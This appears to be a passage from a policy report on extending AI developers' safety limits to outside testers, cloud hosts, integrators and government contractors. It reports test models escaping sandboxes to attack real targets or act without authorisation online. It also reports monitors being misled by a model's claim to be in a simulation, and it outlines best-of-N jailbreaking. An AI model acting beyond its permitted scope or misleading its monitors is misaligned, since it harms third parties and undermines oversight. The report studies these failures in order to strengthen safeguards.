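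Outside testing therefore supports a developer's safety commitments but also puts less protected versions of its models in settings those commitments barely cover. A framework may specify in detail the filters a released model needs but include little about a contractor's sandbox. Even Anthropic's 2024 clause on partners applied to models that partners deployed, and it is unclear whether a test before release counts as deployment.

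The dilemma is less severe if containment replaces the safeguards that testers have to remove. A filter that blocks an attack hides the model's ability, whereas a sealed network lets the model attack a practice target and stops it from reaching anyone else. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

1. Run the tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
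2. Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision before the real tests begin.
3. Confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
4. State which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has none.
5. Monitor the model continuously, stop any run that goes outside these limits and alert a person.

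The sandbox may still connect to Anthropic's service so that the tester can use the model. The weights can therefore stay with Anthropic while the contractor runs the test. This protects the weights from theft and lets Anthropic cut off access, but it does not protect other organisations if the sandbox has another outside connection.

These practices directly address the known failures. Anthropic requires them of outside firms that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and it has resumed such tests. It was still preparing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. According to a person who spoke to Semafor, Irregular went further and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

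Some tests, however, need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during cybersecurity testing and reported in August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. A tester who wants realistic results may have to accept some of this risk or build a convincing imitation of the internet. The internal research model at Irregular had mistaken the real internet for such an imitation.

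When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation as true. A monitor that checks network traffic would be less vulnerable to this mistake because it could detect a connection to a real server regardless of what the model wrote.

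Closer supervision could also weaken a tester's independence, because a developer that can watch and end every run could stop a test that was going badly for its model. Anthropic's practices avoid some of this danger by making the tester responsible for monitoring. It would also help to have a written rule that the developer may interrupt a run only when the model leaves the permitted area, and must record why it did so.

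### When using a contractor becomes a way around the rules

If a vendor's carelessness with a login lets an outsider use a restricted model, the vendor has failed at a task the developer delegated to it, and the outsider has circumvented the developer's limit. The developer may have vetted the vendor badly, but it has not used the vendor to avoid its own rules. The Mythos Preview incident is the nearest documented example, although nobody has shown that the vendor was careless. A contractor's employee who misuses legitimate access can defeat quite good precautions.

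A developer may tell a tester to run a model without filters, waiving its safeguards for a purpose that its safety framework supports. The tester is then doing delegated work. The tests at Irregular fit this description. The attacks on real organisations were accidents, and as far as the evidence shows, neither Irregular nor the developers wanted them.

A developer circumvents its own limits if it gives risky work to a contractor because its rules forbid its own staff to do it. For instance, a developer might promise never to run a model above a certain level of ability without live monitoring, and then pay a contractor to run such a model unmonitored. This would bring about what the promise was meant to prevent. The developer would be responsible even though the contractor never made the promise, because the developer would be giving the instructions and receiving the results.

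No documented case from 2026 shows a developer using a contractor to get around its safety limits. Anthropic also runs cyber evaluations internally with safeguards removed, so it didn't need Irregular to get around a ban. After the incidents, it paused its outside tests and, more briefly, its internal ones, the opposite of what a developer trying to move risk to contractors would do. OpenAI used versions of its models without guardrails in its own environment, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Meta's statement gives too little detail to judge its reasons for using Irregular, but nothing in it suggests evasion.

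No case of such circumvention is known, but few of these contracts are public, so this is only moderate evidence that it does not happen. An investigator would need to see the developer's internal rules, the contractor's instructions and the date the work moved. It would be a strong sign of circumvention if the work left the company soon after a new restriction took effect, under a contract that omitted the restriction.

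A developer can also arrive at the same result unintentionally. Anthropic tightened its own security in the spring of 2026 while its outside tests continued with weaker checks, so some of its riskiest work took place without the improved security. Anthropic appears to have overlooked the difference. A developer that knows about such a difference and keeps sending the work out can much less plausibly call it a mistake.

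## Whether a state can avoid its own limits by using contractors

A state could try to avoid its own legal limits by hiring a contractor to do what the state may not, although no developer is known to have avoided its own safety rules this way. For example, an agency that may not track people without a warrant might pay a company to track them with an AI model on a cloud host's machines, and then argue that the company did the tracking. Whether this works depends on where the limit comes from and on whether the law treats the company's conduct as the state's own, which lawyers call the question of attribution.

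### Three sources of limits

Constitutions and statutes are usually the hardest limits for a government to escape, because courts can enforce them. In the United States, people can sue an agency that has violated their rights, and criminal defendants can ask a judge to exclude evidence the police obtained illegally. Congress can hold hearings and withhold money. But people rarely know that an agency has watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Surveillance by a contractor would be at least as hard to challenge.

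A state owes its obligations under international law mainly to other states. A state injured by a violation can demand that the violation stop and claim compensation, but the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Individuals mostly depend on a government to complain for them, although some treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, let them bring a case to an international court themselves.

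Political declarations are promises a government makes to other governments, and internal directives are rules it sets for its own staff. Officials can enforce them against their subordinates, but outsiders usually cannot. The White House memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Without needing a vote in Congress, it also replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and the associated guidance, which had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid.

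The June memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document offers only "lip service" to rights and privacy law. The criticism seems fair on surveillance, because the law already forbids unlawful surveillance and an agency can authorise much of the rest itself.

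Officials do not always follow internal rules closely either. In 2021 a Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon had also filled only three of ten authorised posts in the group that helps teach the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

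| Source of the limit | Who can enforce it? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and statutes | Courts, if somebody has the right to sue; the legislature | The legislature, or the people who can amend the constitution |
| Treaties and other international law | Other states; international courts with jurisdiction | The states together, though one state can often withdraw |
| Political declarations and internal directives | The government's own officials, under some pressure from the legislature | The government alone |

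### When a contractor acts for the state

Under international law, a state is responsible for an act if the act counts as the state's and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as existing law. Four of them matter most here:

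- **Article 4** covers state organs, such as ministries, armies and police forces. Whatever they do in their official capacity is the state's conduct.
- **Article 5** covers people and companies that are not state organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. A private firm that runs a prison is an example.
- **Article 8** covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
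- **Article 16** covers a state that knowingly helps another state to commit a wrongful act. The helper is responsible for its help if the act would also have been wrongful for the helper to commit.

A contract alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. The easiest case under article 8 is one where the state instructed the company to carry out the act, while control is harder to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that this did not make it responsible for their violations of the law of war. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test to organised armed groups, but in 2007 the court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.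 A government that merely pays for a company's computers and gives it an AI model is therefore probably not responsible for everything the company does with them.

A contractor may also exceed its instructions. A state remains responsible when its own organs, or companies exercising governmental authority, do this. For a contractor under article 8, the state's responsibility depends on whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, according to the Commission's commentary.

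AI agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for, and a state could still be responsible when a contractor's agent does so. If an agency told a contractor to find a suspect and the contractor's model broke into a hospital's database to do it, the state would probably struggle to deny responsibility for the break-in, because it served the assigned task. No court is known to have decided such a case.

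Under the US constitution, courts apply a different test from the one in the Commission's articles. They ask whether a private party acted as an instrument or agent of the government, and government encouragement can be enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests by private railway companies, even where federal rules permitted the tests without requiring them. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted the tests and their results. An agency could therefore be responsible for a contractor's search under American law even if it had too little control over the contractor to be responsible under international law.

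Governments faced a similar problem when they hired private companies to guard bases and question prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan. In September 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which concerns private military and security companies in armed conflicts. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* (2008) lists the United States, Britain and China among the 17. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which started the process with Switzerland, explains in *The Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies* that the document is not itself legally binding. The document collects obligations that states already have and adds good practices, such as licensing and supervising companies.

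Under the Montreux Document, a state retains its international obligations when it hires a company. It may not hand over a task that the law of war reserves for a state official, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp, and it must do what it can to make the company respect the law of war. The document's rules on attribution largely follow the Commission's articles. Its definition of military services includes operating weapons systems, so it could cover a company that runs an AI model for a weapon. The definition would be much harder to apply to a cloud company that only rents out the servers.

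### The argument that the limit no longer applies

A government that wanted to use a contractor to avoid a limit could argue as follows:

1. The law forbids the state to do a certain thing.
2. A contractor does it with a hosted model.
3. The contractor's conduct does not count as the state's.
4. The limit covers only the state's own conduct.

If all four premises are true, the state has obtained the forbidden result without breaking its limit.

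Hosting makes little difference to the third premise. If an agency orders a contractor to search people's messages, the search is the agency's own, whether the model runs on the contractor's machines or on Amazon's. This is true even if the host doesn't know about the order. Hosting may well make the order harder to discover, since another company holds part of the evidence.

The third premise fails when the state gives the order, controls the operation or delegates governmental authority to the contractor. It may hold when a company acts for its own reasons and the state benefits later. But the argument also depends on the fourth premise, and legislators can write a limit that makes that premise false. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, for example, forbids its members to help anyone else do what it prohibits, so a member can breach the treaty even when another party lays the mines.

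Some limits in American law still apply when an agency uses a contractor. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency that hires a contractor to run a system of personal records must apply the Act's requirements to that system. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, bars intelligence agencies from asking anyone else to do what the order forbids. The order is an internal limit that a president can rewrite, but it shows that governments knew contractors could be used to avoid limits long before they used AI.

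### Three ways to get the work done

Suppose an intelligence agency gives a contractor a set of intercepted messages and orders it to identify a journalist's sources with a language model. If the agency is not allowed to do this itself, it cannot avoid that limit by hiring the contractor. The contractor is following instructions, so article 8 applies, and an American court would very probably call the contractor the government's agent. Handing over the messages is also the agency's own act. A violation would be hard to prove in practice, because the order may be secret and the journalist may never learn of the search.

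The state has a better argument when a company sells it a finished product. For example, a firm might collect location data from phone apps, use a model to work out where each person lives, works and worships, and sell the results to advertisers, landlords and police forces. If no agency told the firm to build the product, article 8 does not make the collection the state's conduct, even if an agency later buys a subscription.

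The state's own use of the product is a separate act. A police force that detains somebody because of the firm's report is responsible for the detention, however it got the report. Buying can also turn into ordering over time. If an agency asks the firm to add a neighbourhood, then to report weekly on everyone who visits a certain mosque, the agency is no longer just buying an existing product, and it is probably responsible for at least the new searches. An investigator would therefore want the agency's messages to the firm as well as the purchase contract.

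An allied state may also run the model. The ally's soldiers and spies are organs of that state, so their conduct counts as the ally's. The first state may still be responsible under article 16 for helping, or under article 17 if it directs and controls the ally's wrongful act. In both cases, according to the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, the first state's responsibility derives from the other state's wrongful act. If the ally has not accepted the treaty that binds the first state, its act may not be wrongful. Article 16 would then not apply, though the first state's own treaty may separately forbid helping.

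A state that gives an ally a general-purpose model can also say that it did not know how the ally would use it. This is much less believable if the state helped configure the model for the forbidden task or regularly receives the results. American courts make a roughly similar distinction. Evidence that foreign police gathered on their own is usually admissible, but constitutional limits may apply when American officers took a substantial part in the search.

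### Buying data instead of searching for it

Government purchases of personal data are the best-documented gap of this kind in American law. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of phone company records showing roughly where a robbery suspect's phone had been, using a judge's order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search, and that it generally requires a warrant, because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

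The companies in *Carpenter* had to hand over their records, and the ruling did not decide whether the government may buy similar information. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data, including data from phones in the United States, and that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this.

A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence found the practice troubling in a January 2022 report on commercially available information, which the government declassified in June 2023. The panel wrote that such data now covered nearly everyone, and that much of it was so sensitive that agencies could previously have obtained it only by targeting a particular person, if at all. It accepted that the data was valuable for intelligence work and recommended that the agencies catalogue what they were buying and adopt common standards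 for using it.

The third of the four premises is usually true in these cases. A data broker collects location records because advertisers pay for them, and would do so even if no agency were a customer. The dispute is over the fourth premise, specifically whether a limit on searching also covers buying.

Agencies can argue that buying records forces nobody to do anything, and that it would be odd if only the American government could not buy what a hedge fund or a foreign spy service can. Courts have also traditionally given little protection to information that people voluntarily share with a business. Critics reply that in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court declined to extend this tradition to phone location records, since people can hardly avoid creating them. They add that the records reveal just as much about a person's life when the government buys them, and that the government, unlike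 a hedge fund, can arrest people.

The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the warrant requirement, but the agencies can point out that *Carpenter* was about compelling a company to hand over records, not buying them. Congress could settle the matter by regulating such purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying several kinds of data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

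As Amodei noted, analysing purchased data in bulk once took an impossible number of analysts. Some invented numbers show how much AI changes that. Suppose an agency has bought location records for a million phones, and an analyst needs two hours to work out who owns a phone and describe the owner's habits. At 2,000 working hours a year, the whole set would take:

1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 2,000 = 1,000 analyst-years

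If a model can do an analyst's work for 10 cents a phone, a million phones would cost $100,000. The model would make mistakes, some of which would harm the people concerned, but an agency could easily afford it even if it could never have afforded a thousand analysts.

The analysis might itself count as a search. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York thought that when the government searched a database of communications it had lawfully collected, the search could be a Fourth Amendment event separate from their collection. If judges applied this reasoning to purchased records, an agency might need a warrant before running a model over data it already owned. That would extend *Hasbajrami* considerably, though, because the government had intercepted those communications itself.

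A broker can also run the model and sell only the conclusions. The agency never holds the raw records, so rules about storing or searching them may not apply. A developer's contract with the agency may not prevent this either. OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon restricts what the department does with purchased data on OpenAI's system, but does not stop a broker from using another developer's model.

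### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The latest published version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every strike. An autonomous weapon can meet this standard if commanders understand how it works and set suitable limits beforehand.

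The directive binds the Defense Department's own organisations and does not name contractors. But it covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of weapons, so it applies to most contractors' work through the military service that pays for it. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A company that developed such a weapon with its own money might avoid the first review, but the Pentagon would still have to approve the weapon before fielding it. Hiring a company to operate the weapon would not avoid the directive's duty to follow the law of war, which covers anyone who operates such a weapon.

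The directive has a larger gap for hosted models, because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. A cloud-hosted language model that reads drone footage reports and recommends targets is probably not a weapon system by itself. If a human operator then selects each target, the weapon used in the attack counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This is true even if the operator has 300 suggestions and only a few seconds for each, unless approving them so quickly means that the operator no longer really controls the selection. The directive doesn't specify how much attention the operator must give each target.

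*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover a hosted targeting model regardless of who ran it. Software that changes often would need more reviews, and officials would have to decide where the chain begins, since a model that translates intercepted phone calls might contribute to a strike weeks later.

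Existing rules already complicate updates to autonomous weapons. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms fall outside the earlier approval, and changes made after initial operational testing require further tests. A service that replaced the model in an autonomous weapon within Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would have little time for either step. However, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

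It is unclear whether the 2023 version is still in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it as the most recent. Trump later ordered the Pentagon to update it and then review it every year. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how any faster process would protect testing and human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly-fire and civilian deaths. The order's 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, and there is no clear public sign that the Pentagon met it.

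The Pentagon can revise the directive without immediately making the change public. Congress has required it to notify the congressional defence committees of changes within 30 days, but not the public. Another provision, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the defence secretary to explain each waiver to the same committees within 30 days and state how long it should last.

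The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The only public version of the doctrine dates from 2018. Officials told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but outsiders cannot tell from the 2018 version what the rules will allow next year.

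### The political declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader than the directive and even harder to enforce. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed, among other things, that military AI should comply with international law, that senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and that forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

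The declaration covers military AI in general, so it can apply to a hosted targeting model that Directive 3000.09 excludes. It addresses states and has no separate rules for contractors. The most natural reading is that a system a company runs for an army is still part of that army's AI capabilities, since the declaration would otherwise leave out much of what modern armies use. But it does not cover civilian police forces, data brokers, or most of the surveillance that purchased data makes possible.

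The declaration is not legally binding, so a government can stop following it without formally withdrawing. The June 2026 memorandum does not mention the declaration, and it is unclear how much weight the Trump administration gives it. If the Pentagon used a contractor to do something the declaration discourages, another endorsing state could complain that the United States had broken its commitment, but it could not take the complaint to court.

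## Contract terms and customer checks that follow the model

Companies can close some of the gaps in public law by writing a developer's safety limits into every contract in the chain from developer to user. They can also check who their customers are, monitor what they do and cut off those who break the rules. These measures depend on companies doing work that may drive customers away.

### Flow-down clauses

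A flow-down clause requires a company that accepts a duty to impose the same duty on its subcontractors or customers. Suppose a developer forbids using its model to track people without a warrant and licenses the model to a cloud host. The host sells access to an integrator, which sells a finished product to a police agency. Three contracts link the developer to the agency, and if any one of them omits the ban, it doesn't reach the agency.

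| Where the ban first goes missing | Who has accepted it? | Whom can the developer pursue if the agency tracks people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Host, integrator and agency | The agency, if the contracts give the developer that right; otherwise it must ask the integrator to act |
| Integrator's contract with the agency | Host and integrator | The integrator, if it promised to pass the ban on or to answer for its customers |
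| Host's contract with the integrator | Host | The host, if it promised to pass the ban on |
| Developer's contract with the host | Nobody | Nobody |

In the last case, the integrator might still add a similar ban. The agency would then be making that commitment to the integrator, which could waive the ban without asking the developer. This is roughly how Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to military customers under its own rules while OpenAI banned military use.

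A useful clause therefore has to repeat the ban and say who can enforce it. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it, but they can give an outsider the right to enforce its terms by naming the outsider as a third-party beneficiary. Microsoft's terms for the image models of Black Forest Labs, a German developer, name the developer as a beneficiary. They also require a customer who builds the models into an application to bind its own users to terms at least as protective as the developer's. If the customer learns that a user is breaking those terms, or Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects it, the customer must cut that user off immediately. The customer must also filter content or review it before distribution, and monitor for abuse.

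Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, as published by AWS, are looser because they do not expressly require an integrator to put the Usage Policy into its own contracts. They still allow customers and their users to use Claude only in compliance with the policy, and Anthropic may suspend a customer because of what one of its users did. A careful integrator will therefore include the policy in its contracts anyway, to protect itself. DataRobot (2026), which sells software for building AI applications, requires its users to follow each developer's terms "as though they were utilizing the product or service directly from such provider". It lists Anthropic's policy both for Claude bought from Anthropic and for Claude on Bedrock.

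Other integrators' terms are vaguer. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) consists mostly of links to AWS's terms and AWS's page of developers' terms. IPsoft has its customers agree to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and others but tells them only that these policies "may apply", so a customer could argue that they do not.

An integrator competing for a government contract has a strong incentive to omit the ban, and a developer that never sees the contract will not know. This is the main objection to flow-down clauses, but such a clause at least makes the omission a breach by a company the developer can identify.

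The penalty may still be small. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, neither side usually owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. But if an outsider sues Anthropic because a customer broke the Usage Policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Suspension is quicker, but suspending an integrator also cuts off its innocent customers. Black Forest Labs' approach of removing the individual user is more proportionate and probably more likely to happen.

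### What the three large hosts require

On Bedrock, Anthropic sells Claude to the customer, so its Usage Policy binds the customer directly. The same is true on Google Cloud, whose abuse-monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, subjects the use of Claude to Anthropic's commercial terms or another agreement with Anthropic.

Microsoft offers Claude under two sets of terms. Developers who use Claude through Foundry accept Anthropic's terms. When Claude runs inside Microsoft's own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft generally applies its own Product Terms and treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles data on Microsoft's behalf. An office worker may therefore be using Claude through Copilot even though their employer never accepted Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may have required Microsoft to impose equivalent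 rules, but the contract between them is not public.

The rules for using OpenAI's models also depend on how customers access them. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), a one-page list of rules that customers of the integrator Optro must follow, gives Microsoft's code of conduct for Azure OpenAI and OpenAI's usage policy for the product that uses OpenAI directly. The rules therefore still differed three years after the Pentagon gained access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

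| Route | Does the developer's usage policy bind the customer? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Anthropic; AWS also enforces its own rules |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Yes | Anthropic; Google monitors for violations |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not directly; Microsoft's terms usually apply | Microsoft |
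| OpenAI's models on Azure | Apparently not; Microsoft's code of conduct applies | Microsoft |
| Grok on Microsoft Foundry | Yes | xAI and Microsoft |
| Qwen3 on Amazon Bedrock | Only through Alibaba's public licence | AWS under its own rules |

Google has the clearest flow-down clause among the three hosts. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, dated May 2026, covers models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. A reseller that supplies these models to a customer not covered by Google's standard terms must impose equivalent obligations on that customer and give Google the right to enforce them. These obligations mostly concern the storage and review of traffic. The addendum gives developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI no separate power to enforce them if Google decides not to.

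### Identity checks and vetted access

Contracts do little to stop a customer who lies. Identity checks are meant to address this by linking an account to a real person or organisation, so that a banned user cannot simply return under another name. The checks require reliable documents, someone to examine them and a way to notice when someone else takes over an account.

Developers have sometimes made these checks through a host. According to a reply in the forum thread *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, customers who wanted Claude 3 Haiku on Google's cloud had to fill in a form, which Google shared with Anthropic for approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Foundry customers now select an industry and accept the terms before their first deployment. The industry selection is a weak check by itself, but Anthropic can compare it with the customer's later behaviour.

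Ansari explains that customers are harder to check when they use a finished model than when they train one. A company that rents thousands of chips to train a model is easy to identify and stays for months. Requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software, and one person can spread them over many accounts. A host can verify who opened an account much more easily than who wrote a particular prompt.

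Vetted-access programmes apply stricter checks to a smaller group of customers. Organisations that can show a legitimate need get a less restricted model, while ordinary customers get one that refuses much of the dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology. This reduces the problem Hugging Face had in July 2026, when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis of an attack.

Google Cloud customers can enrol in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and change a setting for recent Opus and Sonnet models to get fewer refusals. Google Cloud then treats that use as Advanced AI, which means that prompts and answers are fully logged and the customer gives up some privacy. The stricter terms don't apply to ordinary use of the same models, such as a bank summarising documents.

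When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special-access programme for biology. It planned to assess an institution's research, biosafety and security controls, and affiliations. Approved institutions would get a model trained to refuse fewer requests, but OpenAI would keep its filters and account enforcement. Keeping those safeguards is sensible because a genuine laboratory can employ a dishonest researcher, but it is harder to arrange when another company operates the filters.

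Vetting may favour large institutions. A well-known bank can prove its identity within days, while an independent security researcher may never satisfy the reviewers. Developers could partly address this by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported software flaws. Vetting also cannot prevent stolen logins or careless insiders, so approved organisations still need monitoring. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, for example, reportedly began with a contractor's access.

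### Companies owned from unsupported regions

Anthropic has long refused to serve certain countries, including China. A Chinese company could get around a location-based ban by buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

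Anthropic argued that companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they operate from an overseas office. It also feared that they would use Claude to train competing models. One objection is that the rule judges companies by their owners instead of their conduct, so it excludes a harmless games studio along with a military supplier. Anthropic's argument about legal demands has some force for access to its most capable models, because a state could also compel the games studio, but it is weaker for routine uses of older models.

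The threshold is less simple than it sounds. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company a 36% economic interest in the Dutch firm:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the Dutch firm, so the Beijing company can probably decide how the Dutch firm uses Claude. Since Anthropic's stated concern is control, the rule should cover the Dutch firm, although someone who only multiplied the ownership percentages would let it through. A founder with 40% of the shares and most of the votes creates the opposite problem, because the founder controls the company without owning a majority of it.

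The host sees only the Dutch firm's account, billing address and payment card. Some share registers are not public, and a nominee can hold shares for someone else. A company may also pass the check in March and have a new owner by June. The check would therefore need to cover the whole ownership chain, and someone would have to repeat it.

A cloud host may know a reseller well but know nothing about the reseller's customers. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock forbid resale without its approval, and Microsoft does not offer Claude on Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which companies buy through Microsoft's resellers. Microsoft gives no safety reason for this exclusion, and billing may well explain it, since the same list excludes student and free-trial accounts. Whatever the reason, the exclusion leaves one fewer company between Anthropic and the user.

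Such restrictions deter resellers that care about their contracts, but probably not unofficial services like those Zhang and colleagues audited. A host could look for signs of resale, such as one small company sending requests in dozens of languages around the clock, but it would need to keep records of its customers' traffic.

### Who monitors the traffic

Developers and hosts divide monitoring differently on each cloud. On Bedrock, AWS reviews the traffic it keeps and shares none of it with developers. On Foundry, Anthropic operates the service, whether the machines belong to Microsoft or to Anthropic, and reviews content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft handles the connection and billing, and may pass usage information to Anthropic.

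Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google must let it share retained prompts and answers with Anthropic so that Anthropic can look for abuse. Google and the developers both run automated tools on the logs of Advanced AI models. Google's pages give different limits for how long the logs are kept, up to 30 days on the monitoring page and up to 60 in the addendum.

The division of responsibility between host and developer can change quickly. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, TomAnthony's forum post *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic* quoted AWS's announcement that customers' data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". By November, AWS was keeping the data itself, so Anthropic depended on AWS to notice a violation.

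For less capable models, a large customer's prompts may not be logged at all. Google normally keeps suspicious prompts for up to 90 days so that staff can check for violations. But customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, and Google Cloud has a version of that agreement for public bodies that buy through resellers. An agency could therefore accept all of Anthropic's policy without either Google or Anthropic keeping the prompts that might show a violation.

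### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. It can still run filters on each request as it arrives and suspend accounts, but it can no longer compare requests over time.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each version may look innocent, or like an isolated mistake that the filter blocked. The attack becomes obvious only when somebody sees the versions together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be hard to recognize from single requests, since they may consist of many ordinary tasks spread over several accounts.

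Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using its Mythos-class models from 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the policies "follow the model" onto Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. This improves on a safeguard that exists only on the developer's own service. The retention requirement also overrode promises customers had already negotiated, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called a huge adjustment for businesses.

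The customers had good reasons to object. A law firm may hold privileged documents, and a bank may hold information that could move a share price. Giving another company a copy of this material creates a new target for thieves and may require the firm to notify all its clients. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does.

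By 1 September Anthropic had offered a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime.

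This design works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen login to write malicious software, the bank will want to know and will probably act on the warning. The design works much less well when the customer is breaking the rules, because a surveillance agency warned about its own surveillance, for example, has no reason to pass the warning on. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so it may keep some independent means of acting, but it has not publicly explained what it learns when a customer ignores a serious warning.

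The compromise would be safer if the customer had to answer each serious warning within a fixed time and the developer could send an independent reviewer when the answers made no sense. The reviewer could work on the customer's premises and report only whether a violation had occurred. Customers with secrets to protect already let outside auditors examine their accounts on similar terms.

### Incident reports and audits

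A developer that cannot read traffic needs the host to report misuse. An older version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms stated that AWS would send Anthropic usage data without customer content, including notice when a customer submitted harmful material. The version dated August 2025 contains no such passage. AWS may still send these notices under its private contract with Anthropic, and the metadata amendment mentioned earlier suggests it can send some information. But customers and outsiders cannot tell what AWS must report or how quickly.

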